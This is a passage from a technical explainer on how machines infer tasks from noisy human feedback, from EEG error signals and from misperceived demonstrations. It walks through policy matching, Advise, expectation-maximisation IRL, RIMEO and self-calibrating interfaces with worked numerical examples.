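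c · q_g(s, a) + (1 − c) · (1 − q_g(s, a)).

The run ended when one goal reached 90%. In *Shared Control of a Robot Using EEG-Based Feedback Signals*, Iturrate, Omedes and Montesano (2013) call their version of the approach policy matching for inverse reinforcement learning, because the device compares its own moves with the best policy for each goal.

If q were exactly 1 for right moves and 0 for wrong ones, this rule would be the noisy likelihood with c in place of 1 − ε. The softmax gives less extreme values of q, so each move shifts the odds between goals less. For example, suppose q for a move is 0.5 under one goal and 0.1 under another, and c is 0.8. The move multiplies the odds of the first goal over the second by 1.9, rather than the 4 that the noisy likelihood would give.

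It also biases the interpretation of a "right" towards goals straight ahead of the cursor and away from diagonal ones, even though the person would have approved the move in either case. For a diagonal goal, two moves are equally good, so neither can have a share above 0.5, while the single best move towards a goal straight ahead can have a higher share.

The method worked anyway. Each person did five runs with goals set by the researchers and five with goals of their own choosing, and the cursor found the goal in all 40. It needed 25 actions on average for the set goals and 21 for the chosen ones. The results for the set goals show how much depended on the decoder:

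| Person | Right actions decoded correctly | Wrong actions decoded correctly | Average actions to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 79% | 16 |
| 2 | 61% | 78% | 43 |
| 3 | 82% | 63% | 23 |
| 4 | 71% | 77% | 17 |

With the chosen goals, the second person's decoder improved to 75% accuracy on correct actions, and the average number of actions fell from 43 to 21. Everyone did the chosen goals last, so practice may have contributed.

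Iturrate and colleagues compare these figures with a random walk, which would take around 150 actions. Information theory gives a harder baseline. A label that is wrong a quarter of the time carries at most 0.19 bits. Becoming 90% sure of one goal out of 25 takes at least 3.7 bits, so about 20 labels on average. The decoder's probabilities carry somewhat more information than plain labels, which lowers this minimum, but an average of 23 actions leaves little room for improvement without a better decoder.

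The learner also seems to have been underconfident. If it had been right exactly 90% of the time when it stopped, it would have had only a 1.5% chance of identifying all 40 goals correctly. Some runs will have ended with confidence well above 90%, so the evidence isn't strong, but one would expect underconfidence from such a cautious rule.

Much of the speed came from having a list of possible goals. *Robot learning and control using error-related cognitive brain signals* (Iturrate Gil, 2014) describes an earlier reinforcement-learning version, in which people needed about 100 actions to teach a device around 80% of the best behaviour, in smaller tasks than this one. That device had to learn what to do in each position separately. On the grid, one brain response changes the probability of all 25 goals, and the best route to each is already known. However, the method can't find a goal that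 isn't on the list.

It is less clear how well the approach works outside a grid. Iturrate, Omedes and Montesano also tried it on a real mobile robot and describe their results with continuous positions and movements as promising but preliminary.

### From two labels to four

*Bayesian learning from multi-way EEG feedback for robot navigation and target identification* (Wirth, Toth and Arvaneh, 2023) used a full confusion matrix for each person's decoder. The decoder sorted brain responses to a robot's moves into four kinds: moving closer to the target, arriving at it, moving further away, and stepping off it. For each possible target, the learner determined which kind the latest move would have been, then looked up how often that person's decoder gave the recorded label to moves of that kind. The researchers estimated each matrix from the decoder's training data only, so errors in the test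 did not affect the estimates.

They compared this with a strategy that treats the latest label as certainly correct and ignores all earlier ones. They ran both strategies in simulations that used recorded responses from eight people.

| Strategy | Correct targets, 9 cells in a row | Correct targets, 20-by-20 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the latest label | 54.9% | 6.4% |
| Bayesian, least evidence required | 61.5% | 62.0% |
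| Bayesian, most evidence required | 98.4% | 98.0% |

On nine cells, the Bayesian learner was only slightly better than the simpler strategy when it required little evidence. The difference became large on the 400-cell grid, where a learner without memory has many more chances to stop in the wrong place. The rise from 62% to 98% came from waiting for more evidence, which took about 60% more steps on the large grid. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the confusion matrix, because the simpler strategy also lacked memory. The simulations also assumed that people's brains would respond to moves on a large grid in the same way as they had responded to moves along a single row.

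### Policy shaping

The same arithmetic appears in interactive reinforcement learning. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced Advise, the method mentioned earlier that treats feedback as correct only with a fixed probability, called the consistency, C. Advise assumes that the teacher knows the right answer but the channel sometimes garbles it, so C is 1 − ε.

Let Δ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels that an action has received in a given state. The probability that the action is the right one is then

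C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.8, two "right" labels make an action 94% likely to be right, and so do three "right" labels and one "wrong". This is the earlier odds formula in another form, applied to one action at a time. Advise therefore needs no list of possible tasks, but it needs feedback in many more states because a label in one state gives no information about any other. The learner multiplies the resulting policy by the one it has learned from environmental rewards.

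Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. In Pac-Man, when only 55% of the labels were correct, Advise did about as well as a learner with no feedback. Three other methods, which converted feedback into rewards or values, did worse than the learner with no feedback. The comparison somewhat favoured Advise, because the researchers gave it the true value of C but tuned the other methods for perfect feedback. When they later varied the reward size in one of those methods, the best setting at 55% was zero, which amounts to ignoring the teacher.

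They also tested Advise with the wrong consistency value. The true value was 0.8, and the teacher commented on half the actions. With an assumed value of 0.55, the feedback hardly helped. With an assumed value of 1, Advise learned faster than with the correct value. The formula uses only the difference between the two counts, so assuming perfect feedback makes the learner follow the majority of labels for each action, and later labels can still reverse that majority. A strict Bayesian learner that assumed perfect feedback would assign zero probability to two contradictory labels.

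Griffith and colleagues recommend the closest available overestimate of C, but warn that overestimates can lead to a poor policy, especially when feedback is rare. Nowak's guarantee instead favours assuming more noise than there is. Advise had a steady supply of labels and an environment that rewarded good play, and the researchers measured the reward it collected along the way, so it benefited from acting early on weak evidence. The grid device learns about the goal only from the feedback signals and may stop after 20 of them. It is safer to assume slightly more noise than the recogniser showed in tests, unless the device can estimate the error rate from the feedback itself.

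## Demonstrations seen through faulty perception

A misread "right" or "wrong" corrupts only one entry in the record. Demonstrations are more fragile because their steps are linked. Each step begins in the cell where the last one ended, so if a camera places the device in the wrong cell once, both the move into that cell and the move out of it are recorded incorrectly. Demonstrations are also long, and a camera that reads 95% of steps correctly will read an entire 20-step demonstration correctly only 36% of the time.

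### How one misread step spoils a trajectory

Suppose the goal is two cells east of the centre, and the person steers the device east twice. The camera records the first action as "west" but correctly records the device's next position as one cell further east. A step west never leads east on the grid, so a learner that checks actions against positions gives this record zero probability under all 25 goals.

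Many learners skip that check because the transition rule is the same for every reward and cancels out when they compare rewards. They therefore miss the contradiction and treat the misread step as a real step away from the goal. With the softmax model and η = 5, this step shifts the odds towards a goal two cells west of the centre by a factor of about 2,200, compared with a factor of 4 for a misread label with a known error rate of 20%.

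A misread state can do the same damage even when the action is read correctly. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee's *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Learned Observation Model* describes a 2022 experiment in which a robot learned to sort onions by watching a person. When the camera missed a blemish, the person appeared to put a good onion into the bin for bad ones.

When demonstrations are recorded inaccurately, collecting more of them doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a driver brakes whenever the car ahead is within 20 metres, but the sensor recording the distance is often off by several metres. The record will show some braking at 25 metres and some failures to brake at 15, so a sharp rule looks like a vague tendency. More data only measure that tendency more precisely. *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem* (Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger, 2023) describes this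 problem in inverse optimal control, which is the engineering counterpart of inverse reinforcement learning and infers a cost to minimise instead of a reward. The paper points out that a plain least-squares estimate stays biased however many noisy demonstrations it uses.

### Treating the true trajectory as hidden

One solution is to model the recorded observations separately from the trajectory itself. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), Kitani and colleagues did this in 2012 to forecast people's movements from noisy images. In their model, observations depend only on the state. *A Hierarchical Bayesian model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (2021) summarises a later method, HiddenDataEM, which fills in stretches of a trajectory that the learner could not see at all.

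*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi, 2017) treats the whole trajectory as hidden and lets each observation depend on both the state and the action. The learner knows the transition rule and the observation model P(o | s, a), the probability of sensor reading o given state s and action a. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as "moved forward", and the learner must find the weights θ.

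For any possible trajectory T, the probability given the observations is

P(T | o) ∝ P(s₁) × Π P(o_t | s_t, a_t) · P(a_t | s_t) · P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

The first factor inside the product asks how well the trajectory explains the sensor readings, the second how likely the demonstrator was to choose those actions, and the third whether the actions lead to the states that follow. The second factor is a problem, because it depends on the reward that the learner is trying to find. Expectation-maximisation gets around this by alternating between two steps:

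1. In the E-step, the learner takes its current guess at the reward, weighs every possible trajectory by the formula above, and computes how often each feature occurs on average.
2. In the M-step, it refits the weights so that a demonstrator with that reward would produce the same average feature counts. Many behaviours would match them, and the learner picks the most random one, following the principle of maximum entropy.

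It repeats both steps until the weights settle. The number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, and three actions over ten steps already allow 59,049 action sequences. Shahryari and Doshi therefore use Gibbs sampling, which redraws one hidden state or action at a time given its neighbours. Expectation-maximisation can get stuck in a local optimum, so the first guess can affect the result.

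### One iteration on a three-step path

A robot in a long corridor chooses "forward" or "stay" at each step. Its choice takes effect 90% of the time, and otherwise the opposite happens. The reward has one feature, worth θ whenever the robot chooses "forward". If the ends of the corridor are too far away to matter, the model's probability of choosing "forward" is e^θ / (1 + e^θ).

The robot chooses "forward" three times and advances three cells. The learner sees every position correctly but misreads 20% of actions, and it reads the second "forward" as "stay". The learner starts with θ = 0, which makes "forward" and "stay" equally likely.

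The second step has two possible explanations. If the robot chose "forward", the learner misread the action (20%) and the robot moved normally (90%), which gives 0.18. If it chose "stay", the learner read the action correctly (80%) and the robot slipped forward (10%), which gives 0.08. The probability that it chose "forward" is therefore 0.18/0.26, or 69%.

| Step | Action as read | Robot advanced? | Probability of "forward", first E-step | Second E-step |
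|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | forward | yes | 97% | 99.6% |
| 2 | stay | yes | 69% | 94% |
| 3 | forward | yes | 97% | 99.6% |

The first E-step gives an average of 2.64 "forward" choices out of three, or 88%. The M-step finds the weight that produces this share, θ = 1.99. A learner that treated the readings as correct would count two out of three and get θ = 0.69. In the second E-step, the new weight makes it even more likely that the "stay" was a misreading.

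The learner needed to see the positions to determine whether the second action was a misreading. Without them, the iterations would settle with that action at 47%.

The method can also mistake a real choice for a misreading. If the robot had really chosen to stay at the second step and then slipped forward, the learner would have done the same arithmetic and discounted that choice. In this small example, further iterations would increase θ without limit, because nothing in the record favours "stay" strongly enough to prevent it. A longer record would include some real choices to stay, which would limit θ.

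### Listening to a patrolling robot

Shahryari and Doshi tested the method on a learner robot that had to slip past a patrolling robot to reach a goal. The learner hid where it could hear the patroller but rarely see it. Loudness falls with the square of the distance, so the learner could estimate from a single reading how far away the patroller was, but not what it was doing. The learner therefore fitted a curve to the loudness over each time step and used the curve's parameters as the observation. When the patroller came into view, the learner used a range sensor instead.

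They compared this with a simpler learner that picks the likeliest state and action at each step and then runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on the result. They measured how much value each learned policy loses compared with the patroller's true policy. In simulations of the patrol, and of a drone that the learner could only hear, expectation-maximisation did better than the simpler method as they added noise to the sound, but it was slower.

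They also ran ten trials of each method with physical robots, counting a trial as successful if the learner reached the goal unseen within 30 minutes. Expectation-maximisation succeeded seven times, the simpler method four times, and attacking at a random moment once. If the first two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 37% of the time. For expectation-maximisation and random attacks, the equivalent figure is only about 2%.

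The simpler method is also a weak baseline because, as Shahryari and Doshi note, it ignores the transition rule and the demonstrator's policy. A fairer baseline would pick the single most likely trajectory as a whole. In the corridor example, this would correctly give "forward" three times. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence for using the dynamics to correct misreadings than for averaging over many trajectories.

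### Learning the observation model as well

A designer who has to supply the observation model, P(o | s, a), may not know how often a camera confuses one action with another. RIMEO, which Arora and colleagues introduced with their onion-sorting robot, estimates this model from the recogniser's output.

In RIMEO, the learner receives batches of recognised state–action pairs, each with the recogniser's confidence score. The designer supplies yes-or-no observation features, such as whether an onion is blemished. RIMEO assumes that the recogniser gets each feature right with some fixed probability, independently of the others. The chance of mistaking one pair for another is then the product of these probabilities for the features on which the pairs agree, and one minus the probability for each feature on which they differ. The onion task has 22 states and five actions, so a full confusion matrix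 would have 12,100 entries, whereas RIMEO needs only eight numbers.

RIMEO finds these probabilities by requiring their product for each observed pair to equal the recogniser's average confidence in that pair. Many sets of probabilities may satisfy this, and RIMEO chooses the one with maximum entropy. For example, if the probabilities for two features must multiply to 64%, it sets each to 80% rather than one to 100% and the other to 64%. It then samples possible true trajectories and refits the reward, much as Shahryari and Doshi do. To learn online, it carries a running summary from batch to batch.

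Arora and colleagues compared RIMEO with three baselines. They built one of these, RIFOM, for the comparison. It also estimates an observation model but assumes that the recorded pairs are the true ones. The other two, MLIRL (maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning) and AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks), do not estimate an observation model. A simulated robot arm then used each learned policy to sort 24 onions, half of them blemished.

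| | Agreement with the person's actions | Blemished onions binned (of 12) | Good onions binned (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | | 7 | 0 |
| RIMEO | 96% | 8 | 1 |
| RIFOM | about 70% | 8 | 3 |
| MLIRL | similar to RIFOM, but erratic | 7 | 3 |
| AIRL | at most 48% | 5 | 4 |

RIMEO beat RIFOM by only two onions in the sorting itself, so the agreement figures are better evidence. RIMEO also beat the baselines in a patrol task where the recogniser misread two features 30% of the time. None of the baselines had the true observation model, so the results don't measure how much accuracy the learner loses by estimating it.

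RIMEO has two guarantees. The likelihood of the demonstrations rises with each batch, as long as the earlier data far outnumber the new. And with high probability, the log-likelihood under the learned reward is at most 2Kε/(1 − γ) below that under the true reward, where K is the number of reward features and ε combines several estimation errors. One part of ε is the error in the observation model multiplied by the trajectory length and the number of observation features. With three-step trajectories, eight observation features, 11 reward features and γ = 0.9, an error of one percentage point in the observation model adds 53 to the bound. A bound this loose is little use for judging accuracy on a real task.

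The proof assumes that every observation feature appears in the first batch. It also assumes that the estimated observation model approaches the true one as data accumulate, which will not happen if the recogniser is consistently overconfident. The features should also be independent. Arora and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.03 between pairs of features, but strong positive and negative correlations could cancel out in that average.

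### Newer methods

RIMEO still needs a designer to list the reward features. Arora (2023), in *Framework and Algorithms for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Imperfect Observations*, removed this requirement with robust-AIRL, which extends AIRL by sampling hidden trajectories but needs a known observation model. In a patrol task with a 5% chance of misreading certain actions, a learner using robust-AIRL got past the patroller in 59% to 66% of attempts, compared with 45% to 53% for ordinary AIRL.

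Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, avoid reconstructing trajectories. Their method needs only certain averages over states and actions, which it corrects for noise. For example, if recorded distances have a variance of 13 and the sensor's noise has a variance of 4, the true distances have a variance of 9. The method then estimates the cost by convex optimisation, which cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum, and they prove that the estimate converges to the true cost. But they assume that the noise distribution is known, stays the same over time and does not depend on what the demonstrator is doing. A camera that misreads actions mostly when a hand blocks its view would violate the last assumption.

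Other evidence in a demonstration can also protect a learner that copies actions without inferring a reward from perception errors. In *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, Malili (2026) trained simulated robot arms on demonstrations with noisy object positions. People steer the arm towards the object, so the arm's position hints at where the object is, and the trained policies relied on this. On one task, policies trained with 12 millimetres of noise responded to the object reading 23% as strongly as policies trained without noise.

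The protection weakened once the policies controlled the arm, because the arm's position then reflected what they had inferred about the object. When Malili shifted the readings by a constant amount, all 15 policies that met the study's entry criteria followed the shift more than expected from their behaviour on demonstrations. Context that exposes a misreading in a person's demonstration may therefore be missing when the machine acts alone.

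### Misperceived or badly demonstrated?

"Noisy demonstrations" often means something other than faulty perception. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses it for demonstrations in which a random action sometimes replaces the chosen one and is carried out. When this happened half the time, the method's score in a video game fell only from 11,453 to 10,735. This result is not evidence that the method could cope with a faulty camera, because the actions were recorded accurately.

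If a person steps west by mistake, the device ends up further west, but if the camera misreads a step east as a step west, the device still ends up further east. A learner given the later positions can often distinguish these cases, as in the corridor. Rickenbach and colleagues use one noise term for both human error and measurement error, and they compute the states from the recorded inputs, so their data contain no separate positions to check the inputs against. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) models noise in both states and inputs, but it treats imperfect demonstrations as measurement noise.

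A model that accounts only for human carelessness will attribute the camera's mistakes to the person. Suppose a camera misreads 20% of a demonstrator's actions at random and the true η is 5. A learner that knows the goal is two cells east and fits η to the record will get about 2. It will therefore estimate that the person chooses the best action 75% of the time instead of 98%, and asking for more careful demonstrations won't change that estimate much.

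The misattribution doesn't always hurt performance. Arora compared robust-AIRL with SSRR, a method built for bad demonstrations. SSRR looks for a reward that would let the machine outperform its demonstrator. Both methods learned from misperceived demonstrations by simulated walking or hopping robots.

| Robot | Average return, robust-AIRL | Average return, SSRR | Correlation with true reward, robust-AIRL | Correlation with true reward, SSRR |
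|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,810 | 2,050 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Walker | 1,390 | 1,932 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Half Cheetah | 1,662 | 1,555 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

SSRR produced better movement in two of the three cases, but the reward it learned was less like the demonstrator's in all three. It is a reasonable choice for running fast but less suitable for finding out what the demonstrator wanted.

Recorded decisions sometimes don't show whether a demonstrator made mistakes or acted on information missing from the data. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine doctors who give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to the rest. If the dataset omits blood pressure, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may lead to the conclusion that B is better and that a quarter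 of the decisions were mistakes. It is just as plausible that every decision was right and the dataset omits the reason. The choice between these explanations depends on whether one trusts the doctors or the data more.

Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors' decisions were sensible. Their method first fits one reward to all the records, then finds the smallest adjustment for each patient that makes the remaining decisions look sensible. On real intensive-care data, these adjustments raised the share of treatment decisions the method could match from 63% to 89%. The rise alone doesn't show that information was missing, since enough adjustments for each patient could explain any decision, including a bad one. The size of the adjustments is more informative. It fell from 13.7 to 5.6 when the researchers gave the method all the recorded measurements instead of only the time.

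With more data, Wang and colleagues' estimate converges on the true cost despite misperception, provided the noise distribution is known. But *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the task itself, no number of demonstrations removes the resulting bias.

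## Estimating the task, the error rate and the meaning of signals together

RIMEO, the method behind the onion-sorting robot, uses a camera's output to estimate how often the camera is wrong. The grid device can do something similar with the labels "right" and "wrong". Each task hypothesis predicts a label for every move, so the share of recorded labels that contradict a hypothesis would be the recogniser's error rate if that hypothesis were true.

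### When only the error rate is unknown

Suppose the device has ten signals about moves for which goals A and B predict opposite labels. A matches eight of them and B matches the other two. If the designer knows that the error rate ε is 20%, the odds in favour of A are 4^6, or 4,096 to 1.

If ε is unknown, the learner can give each goal the error rate that makes the observed signals most likely, up to a limit of 50%. For A, that rate is 20%, which gives the likelihood of 0.0067 calculated earlier. For B, it is 50%, which gives a likelihood of 0.5^10, or 0.0010. The odds in favour of A drop to about 7 to 1, because the learner can now explain the signals under B by assuming the recogniser guesses at random.

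Suppose the learner also receives 20 signals about moves that A and B judge alike, and 16 of them match. If the error rate were known, these signals would cancel out. Here it is unknown, and they help by showing that the recogniser is not guessing. A now matches 24 of 30 signals, which implies an error rate of 20%, and B matches 18, which implies 40%. The odds in favour of A rise to about 177 to 1. A strict Bayesian learner would instead average over all rates from zero to 50%, which gives odds of about 30 to 1 before the extra signals and 170 to 1 after them.

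Once the task is clear, the learner can estimate the error rate ε from the mismatches between the task and the labels. Here the estimate is 20%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. This estimate tends to be slightly low because the learner chose the task that best matched the labels.

The learner needs the 50% limit on the error rate to infer that "right" means right. Without the limit, B could be paired with an error rate of 80%, and the two goals would tie exactly.

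### Checking feedback against something else

Two interactive-learning methods from 2020 estimate the quality of feedback while they learn a policy. Neither infers a reward function, and they rely on different outside checks.

He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, introduced ABLUF, which allows for people who praise near misses. It assumes that a person has one preferred action λ in each situation and praises an action a with probability

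μ₊ · exp(−(a − λ)² / 2σ²).

Here μ₊ is how often the person praises the ideal action, and σ controls how quickly that rate falls as actions get further from the ideal. A similar formula covers criticism, and the person can also give no feedback. ABLUF averages over the unknown praise and criticism rates, finds the preferred actions that best explain the history, adjusts σ and repeats.

In one experiment with ABLUF, 40 students taught a lamp how bright it should be for reading, watching videos and talking. ABLUF needed 6.0 steps per activity. A method that assumed a fixed 10% error rate and that people praise only the best action needed 8.2. Students who set the brightness themselves needed 7.9, because they had to compare similar levels to find the one they liked. ABLUF also did better than the fixed-rate method when 40 people trained a virtual dog to catch rats. In simulations, it beat versions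 of itself with σ fixed at a wrong value, but not a version given the true value.

ABLUF needs no reward from the environment. It assumes that the best action draws the most praise and the least criticism, and the person decides when training is finished. The students gave feedback by pressing buttons, so almost all the errors were their own rather than a recogniser's. A recogniser that usually swapped praise and criticism would violate ABLUF's assumption, and the only remaining safeguard would be the person's refusal to end training.

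*Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, by Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, presents REPaIR, an algorithm that needs a correct reward function. After each episode, the robot adds up its reward and records the best total it has achieved after each combination of state, action and feedback. REPaIR assigns more trust to praise if the best total is high, and to criticism if it is low. It keeps feedback with high trust, discards feedback with middling trust and inverts feedback with very low trust. Because it estimates trust separately for each state and action, it can handle a camera that fails only where the robot's arm blocks the view.

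Kessler Faulkner and colleagues simulated a robot that had to place six objects in two bins, and varied the share of states with correct feedback. They combined REPaIR with Policy Shaping, the method that uses the consistency value C, and compared it with Policy Shaping alone at ten values of C. When feedback was correct in 40% of states, the combination beat all ten. When it was correct in every state, the combination beat six and lost to three. On a real robot arm that had to grasp a cup, the combination had the highest average score, but with five runs per method the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44).

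Episode totals are a coarse check on individual feedback. In the bin task, success adds 100 points and any other step subtracts one. If the robot puts one object too many in a bin, takes it out and then succeeds, it still gets almost the maximum. REPaIR then assigns very little trust to feedback that correctly called the extra object "wrong", and with the thresholds used for Policy Shaping, it would probably invert that feedback.

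The grid device could not use REPaIR at all, since the reward function is what it is trying to find.

### Some known words and some new ones

The methods described so far assume that the intended meaning of each label is known. In *Simultaneous Acquisition of Task and Feedback Models* (2011), Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer drop part of that assumption. Their inverse reinforcement learner must infer the task, the teacher's way of giving feedback, and the meaning of some unfamiliar words.

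An example in the slides by Lopes shows the reasoning without noise. A robot has to stack one of two objects on the other, but does not know which goes on top. The teacher either stays silent after a right action and names the correct action after a wrong one, or names the action after a right one and stays silent after a wrong one. The two possible tasks and two protocols make four combinations.

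1. The robot grasps object 1 and hears nothing. Either object 1 goes on top and silence means approval, or object 2 goes on top and silence means disapproval.
2. Holding object 1, the robot tries to grasp object 2. The teacher uses a phrase it already knows, "release on object". Only the first combination fits, so object 1 goes on top and silence means approval.
3. In a later attempt, the robot starts by grasping object 2, and the teacher says "AgarraVer", which it has never heard. Since the robot should have grasped object 1, the new word must mean "grasp object 1".

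With noisy feedback, each of these deductions becomes a shift in probability. In the larger simulated task in the slides, a robot had to work out which object to pick up and where to take it, with eight known symbols and eight unknown ones. Lopes and colleagues report that the robot could learn the task from noisy, ambiguous feedback, and that choosing its own questions shortened the training.

Two years later, Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Robot Learning Simultaneously a Task and How to Interpret Human Instructions*, had a robot learn without any known words. It had to arrange cubes in a pattern that the teacher had in mind. *An intriguing AI paradigm*, by Grizou, explains that the teacher could say "dog" for correct and "cat" for incorrect, and the robot would have to work that out too. They tested the method in simulation with recorded spoken words, which could express feedback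 or guidance. The robot learned the words and the task together, then learned a second task much faster because it could already interpret the words. When the robot knew some words from the start, extra unknown words still helped it learn more efficiently.

According to Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, the 2013 paper reports performance only under erroneous evaluative feedback, so it doesn't show what happens when the teacher's guidance is wrong.

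### Why consistency can replace a dictionary

Grizou (2022), in *Interactive introduction to self-calibrating interfaces*, gives a version of the problem simple enough to solve by hand. A screen shows the digits 0 to 9, some yellow and some grey. The user has a digit in mind and presses one of nine blank buttons to indicate its current colour. The colours change after every press. The user privately decides which buttons mean yellow and which mean grey, and there are 510 ways to do this if each colour has at least one button.

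The machine doesn't need to go through all 510. Suppose the user presses the top-left button twice, and the digit 4 was yellow the first time and grey the second. If the user wanted a 4, the button would have to mean both colours, so the machine rules out 4. It rules out other digits the same way until one is left, and the meanings of the buttons the user pressed follow from that digit. The first press of any button reveals nothing, so this takes more presses than an interface with coloured buttons.

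A single misreading would eliminate the correct digit, just as it would eliminate the correct goal in a learner that assumes perfect recognition. Noisy signals therefore call for a measure of how consistent each hypothesis is. Suppose the grid device has recorded 20 words, ten of them "dog" and ten "cat":

| Assumed goal | "dog" after right / wrong moves | "cat" after right / wrong moves | Labels that the other signals predict correctly |
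|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 / 1 | 1 / 9 | 18 of 20 |
| B | 6 / 4 | 4 / 6 | 12 of 20 |
| C | 1 / 9 | 9 / 1 | 18 of 20 |

If the goal were B, the person would be using both words almost at random. That is unlikely for someone trying to teach, so B is a poor hypothesis. A and C fit equally well, but they require opposite meanings for the two words.

### The 2014 method step by step

In the experiments by Grizou and colleagues, each recorded brain response was a list of 34 numbers, and the learner had no decoder to classify it as "right" or "wrong". Their method builds one decoder for each of the 25 possible goals.

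1. For each goal, the learner labels every past signal as that goal implies, allowing for the teacher error rate α of 0.1.
2. It trains a classifier on those labels. The classifier models "right" signals as one cloud of points and "wrong" signals as another, each with its own centre and spread. Under the true goal the clouds should separate well. Under a false goal, each contains a mixture of both kinds of signal, so they overlap.
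3. It tests each classifier by leave-one-out prediction. The learner removes one signal, trains on the rest, and checks how well the result accounts for the removed signal. It repeats this for every signal.
4. It multiplies the results into a score for each goal and compares the scores.

The score is

P(D | g) ≈ Π_i Σ_c Σ_l p(e_i | c, θ₋ᵢ) · p(c | l, θ₋ᵢ) · p(l | s_i, a_i, g).

The rightmost factor is the probability that goal g implies label l for move i. The middle factor, the classifier's confusion matrix, gives the probability that the classifier outputs c for a signal whose label is l. The first factor is the probability of the recorded signal e_i given c. θ₋ᵢ stands for a classifier trained without signal i. If the classifier for a goal is unreliable, its confusion matrix spreads the probability over both labels, so each signal has little influence.

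Leaving out the test signal matters because, with 34 numbers per signal, a flat boundary can perfectly separate almost any set of 35 signals, however arbitrary the labels. Only predicting new signals can show which labels correspond to something in the data. For the same reason, the learner computes its first scores on brain data only after receiving 44 signals.

Grizou and colleagues call the result a pseudo-likelihood because a proper posterior over goals and decoders has no closed form. They had also tried a marginal likelihood, which depends only on how spread out the clouds are, but it could not reliably identify the goal when the clouds overlapped.

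The device accepts a goal when its score is at least nine times each rival's (the threshold β is 0.9). This is weaker than 90% confidence in the goal. If each of the 24 rivals scored one ninth as much as the winner, and the scores were true likelihoods, the winner would have a probability of only 27%. The device then moves to the accepted goal and relabels all past signals according to it, so every hypothesis about the next task starts with the same partly trained decoder.

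### When opposite readings fit equally well

A and C in the table of words show the main weakness of judging by consistency. Grizou and colleagues illustrate it with a T-shaped world of seven cells, where the goal is at either the left or the right end of the bar.

If the device only moves left and right along the bar, it might receive "dog" after every step left and "cat" after every step right. This feedback is consistent with the goal being on the left and "dog" meaning "correct", but also with the goal being on the right and "dog" meaning "wrong". Even a thousand more steps along the bar would not show which is true.

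If the device only moves up and down the trunk, the problem is reversed. A step up is correct for both goals, so the device learns that "dog" means "correct" but learns nothing about where the goal is. Unless it already knows what the words mean, it needs these trunk moves, which are either correct for both goals or wrong for both, to learn the meanings. It can then identify the goal from moves that are correct for only one goal.

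On the five-by-five grid, 43 of the 125 possible moves have the same label whether the goal is in one corner or the opposite one. These moves are attempts to walk into a wall or to stay put in a cell that is neither goal, so they are wrong in both cases. The device can learn which signal means "wrong" by making some of them. In the live experiments, the cursor's goal-reached action broke the symmetry.

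Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, analyse the same ambiguity for a learner that has no list of tasks. It looks for a policy and a decoder that together produce as much decoded reward as possible, compared with acting at random. If the signal depends only on whether the action was right, this difference equals

(V(policy) − V(random)) × Δ,

where V is the true share of right actions and Δ is how much higher the decoder's average output is after right actions than after wrong ones. A good policy with a good decoder makes both factors positive. But the worst policy with an inverted decoder makes both negative, and their product is positive too.

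To break the tie, Xie and colleagues require random behaviour to be sufficiently bad. With two actions, one of them right, random choice is right half the time and the two solutions score the same. On the grid, for any goal, 41 of the 125 moves are right. The best policy therefore beats random movement by 67 percentage points, while the worst is only 33 points below random, so the correct solution scores higher. This means that if the device moves at random, the rarer signal is the one for "right".

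The condition that signals depend only on correctness is hard to meet, since someone might say "dog" differently after a step left than after a step right. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) relaxes this condition by letting the signal also depend on the action, but not on the situation.

### Simulated and recorded signals

Grizou and colleagues first tested their method on artificial signals of varying quality, measured as the accuracy a classifier would reach given the true labels. For each condition they ran 100 simulations of up to 500 steps, with a planner that chose moves likely to distinguish between the hypotheses.

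When the signals supported an accuracy of 50% to 60%, the device never became confident enough to choose a goal within 500 steps. Above 90%, it completed more than 30 tasks on average in the same number of steps. Varying the number of features from 2 to 30 affected the speed much less than signal quality did.

The device almost always identified the first task correctly. Across all the simulations with artificial signals, it was wrong nine times, five with signals in the 70–80% range and four in the 80–90% range. Poor signals therefore mostly slowed the device down.

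They then used real brain responses from earlier recordings and compared the method with standard calibration, in which the classifier first learns from a session of labelled responses. The calibration sessions had 200, 300 or 400 examples, 80% of them responses to correct moves, and counted towards the 500 steps.

| Accuracy that the signals support | First task correct, self-calibration | First task correct, the three calibration lengths |
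|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 100% | 23% to 50% |
| 60–70% | 100% | 31% to 41% |
| 70–80% | 100% | 32% to 55% |
| 80–90% | 100% | 53% to 57% |
| 90–100% | 100% | 73% to 76% |

The 100% figures do not necessarily mean that every run finished, because a learner that stays undecided makes no mistakes. With 200 calibration examples, the standard method completed about as many correct tasks as self-calibration, but also many wrong ones.

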